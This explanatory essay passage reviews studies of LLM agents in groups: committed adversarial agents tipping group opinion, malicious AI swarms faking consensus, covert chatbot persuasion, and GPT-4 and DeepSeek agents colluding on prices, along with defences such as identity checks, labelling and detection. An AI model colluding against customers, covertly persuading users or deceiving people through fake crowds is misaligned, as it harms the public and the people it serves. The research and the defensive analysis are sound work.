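The paper's abstract warns that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can cause a lasting shift, but in its main example 35 committed agents, 41% of the total, faced 50 ordinary ones. The model was Gemma 3 27B, and the topic was whether gender should follow self-identification or biological sex. In a separate test, the researchers gradually raised the number of committed agents to at most 30 and the group also flipped, so 35 was probably more than necessary. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents caused no lasting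 change.

De Marzo and colleagues report that attackers making up fewer than 10% of the group were enough to tip it in some cases. In the table, that happens only when conformity is weak and the group has no bias. A small group with weak conformity can also drift from one state to the other by chance, so the change may not last. "Small numbers" fits some topics, but for others the attackers would need to make up about a third of the group.

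Strong conformity gives more topics a second resting point but makes the group harder to push from one to the other. Over 60% of topics had two resting points for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Larger models in the same family tended to conform more. Larger groups had a weaker bias and, unlike in the 2025 results, conformed about as much as smaller groups or more, so they may be slightly easier to trap.

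Attackers may also need fewer agents than the formula suggests, because each agent responds to the opinions it sees. If agents read a stream of posts and five attackers each post three times as often as everyone else, the five have as much influence as 15 ordinary agents. An attacker could even show a single agent a list of invented peers.

"Misalignment" in this paper means that a group has settled against its members' own bias, which is different from doing harm. On a disputed political question, people would disagree about which outcome was bad. The agents saw only names and positions, with no arguments or evidence, and any model with a reasoning setting had it off or at its lowest level. Some changes in wording gave a topic a second stable outcome or removed it. The study is good evidence that these models follow majorities, but weaker evidence that agents doing real work would abandon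 a position they had reasons for.

An agent in a tipped group still gives its usual answer when questioned alone, so ordinary safety tests would miss the problem. An operator could check for it inexpensively by regularly putting the group's question to fresh copies of the agent that cannot see the others' answers, and investigating if their answers differ from the group's.

### Faking a critical mass of people

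People also look at what others are doing before they act, and software can now imitate those others. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. They mainly fear "synthetic consensus", in which seemingly independent accounts in many communities express the same view and like each other's posts, and real people adjust their opinions to what looks normal.

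In the earlier threshold example, a committed share of 12% tipped the group. At that share, tipping an online community of 10,000 people would take about 1,370 fake accounts, which their owner could delete once enough real people had joined. A swarm could also keep a popular cause from starting by making it look unpopular or by harassing the first people to speak up. Losing those people can stop everyone who would have joined after them, as in Granovetter's second crowd.

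Past campaigns are less alarming. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that such campaigns were slow and expensive because people had to run them, and that AI removes this limit. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Africa, still describes swarms as a plausible near-future development. Cheaper messages will also be of limited help to such campaigns if the main obstacle is getting people to notice a message at all.

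The best recent evidence on that obstacle is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group had an ordinary chatbot until a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

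| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change was too small to distinguish from zero, although the change in overall attitude was statistically significant. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics. Lack of exposure was only part of the explanation for the small change, since people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the argument saw it more often but did not change their views more. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

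This is strong evidence that a company could not quietly change its users' politics by altering a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about swarms, because each person used one chatbot in private and saw no crowd. A fake crowd can change what people do without changing what they think of the issue. Most of the blue and green societies abandoned a harmful norm after a poll showed members what the others already wanted, and a false poll could presumably have kept the norm in place.

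Still, a swarm has the same difficulty reaching people. Its fake supporters can make an opinion look common for months, but workers who strike because of them will discover the deception on the first morning, when those supporters don't appear on the picket line. The workers may then not believe the next appeal, even if it is genuine.

### Agreement at other people's expense

A group's success can be bad for people outside it. Sellers of the same product face a collective action problem, because all would earn more if all kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the others. Customers benefit when the sellers fail to solve it. One game in the tests of mediators and contracts counted two sellers as cooperating when they stopped undercutting each other, but the game didn't include the customers who would pay the higher prices.

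Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. They soon set prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the goal of profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

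Agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose substantially. A 2026 version of the paper reports that the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1.

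| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

When there are four or more sellers, they have trouble acting together, as large groups do, and this protects the customer. Most differences between sellers also protect the customer, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

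Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer. Agents that saw all past prices and chose a new one each round kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose a set of prices to draw from at random. These agents moved towards competitive prices. When the two types met, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that to judge such agents, regulators need to know what data they receive and how often they act, as well as their prompts and underlying models.

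Cascades can harm the group itself as well as outsiders. De Marzo and colleagues give the example of flash crashes, in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse within moments. Bank runs work similarly, because each depositor has more reason to withdraw when others do.

AI agents could make bank runs faster if many customers used the same one. Suppose a false rumour makes 11% of a bank's customers withdraw their money. If everyone else's agent is set to withdraw once 10% of customers have, the agents empty the bank in the next round. If the other customers' thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the run takes about 20 rounds, which gives the bank time to deny the rumour. However, identical agents would not react to a scare that made fewer than 10% withdraw, so small scares might give no warning that the bank was at risk. These predictions come from the threshold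 model, and real customers would differ in more than their thresholds.

Variety among agents therefore helps against both price-fixing and runs, but buying agents from several companies may not provide much variety. In the study of 100 opinion pairs, most pairs of models leaned the same way across topics, even when the models came from different companies.

### Checking who is real, and what that costs

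The most direct defence against fake crowds is to require proof that each account belongs to a person. Schroeder and colleagues consider better proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they list serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks endanger privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to stay safe. A site could verify people, let them post anonymously, and repeat the check from time to time. It could also charge a small fee, but at $1 per account the 1,370 fakes in the example would cost only $1,370. A fee high enough to stop a government would also keep out many ordinary people.

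To prevent a false critical mass, a site mainly needs to count each person only once, whether they use one agent or a thousand. It does not need to collect names or ban agents. This rule is easier to justify than one that allows only humans to take part, which would exclude people who use an agent because they lack time or don't speak the language. But it would not stop people from selling their vote or renting out their accounts.

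Labelling AI agents is cheaper but less effective. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were just as persuasive with an AI label as with a human expert's name. Most participants believed the labels. But in bargaining, people gave worse terms to players labelled as AI. Labelling could therefore cost honest users money without making propaganda less convincing, and a malicious swarm would not label itself anyway. Labels are more useful if a site uses them to exclude agents from its totals.

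Detection has to cover the accounts that nobody labels. Programs can look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, but real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Suppose 1% of accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of genuine accounts. More than two thirds of the accounts it flags will belong to real people. That may be acceptable if the site only gives less weight to likes from flagged accounts, but not if it deletes the accounts. Sites also have a financial reason not to detect fake activity, since it can raise the figures that their advertising income depends on. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest audited figures for bot traffic and no advertising revenue for content that swarms spread.

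A site could also hide the number of likes or supporters, which would give a swarm less to fake. But genuine movements need those numbers, because people who would leave a social network together can't know that unless they can see how many others want to leave. Conditional pledges that stay sealed until enough people have signed would be a better compromise, provided each person can make only one.

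Pricing agents need nearly the opposite approach, because sellers use visible prices to coordinate. Keppo and colleagues suggest limiting data-sharing between competitors and encouraging firms to use different algorithms. Regulators could restrict what competitors share privately but should keep prices public, since customers need them to find the cheapest seller. Regulators could also test pricing agents in simulated markets with the same data and update schedule the agents will have in use. Stock exchanges already use trading curbs against sudden cascades, pausing the market when prices move too fast. A similar pause on withdrawals would give a bank time to answer a rumour, but some customers would be unable to pay rent that day, and fear of a pause might make others withdraw sooner.
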